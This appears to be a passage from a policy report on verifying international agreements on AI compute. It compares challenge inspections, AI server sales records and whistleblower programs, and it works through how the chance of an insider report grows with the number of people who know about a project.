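Challenge inspections let one party demand a visit to a site it suspects. Six of the eight proposals include them. They avoid the problem of choosing among 235,000 hosts only if something has already drawn attention to the right one. A sales record showing two AI servers delivered to a company with no declared cluster would be a much better reason for a visit than a flat electrical load. Sales records also combine well with the other methods, because they don't depend on what the building looks like or how much power it uses.

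Whistleblower programs, which protect or reward insiders who report violations, appear in five of the eight proposals. Baker and colleagues count them among six largely independent layers of verification, along with staff interviews and national intelligence work. They consider whistleblowing simple enough to introduce soon, but say its effectiveness depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

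The number of people matters in the same way as the number of sites in random inspections. If each person who knows about a project has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.95^(number of people)

The chance is 99% with 100 people and 14% with three. A run spread over many sites involves electricians, internet providers and building staff at each site, and Parshall estimates that maintaining 131 sites would occupy one or two full-time technicians. A single 16-chip cluster needs hands-on repair only about once a year, and a few people could install and run it.
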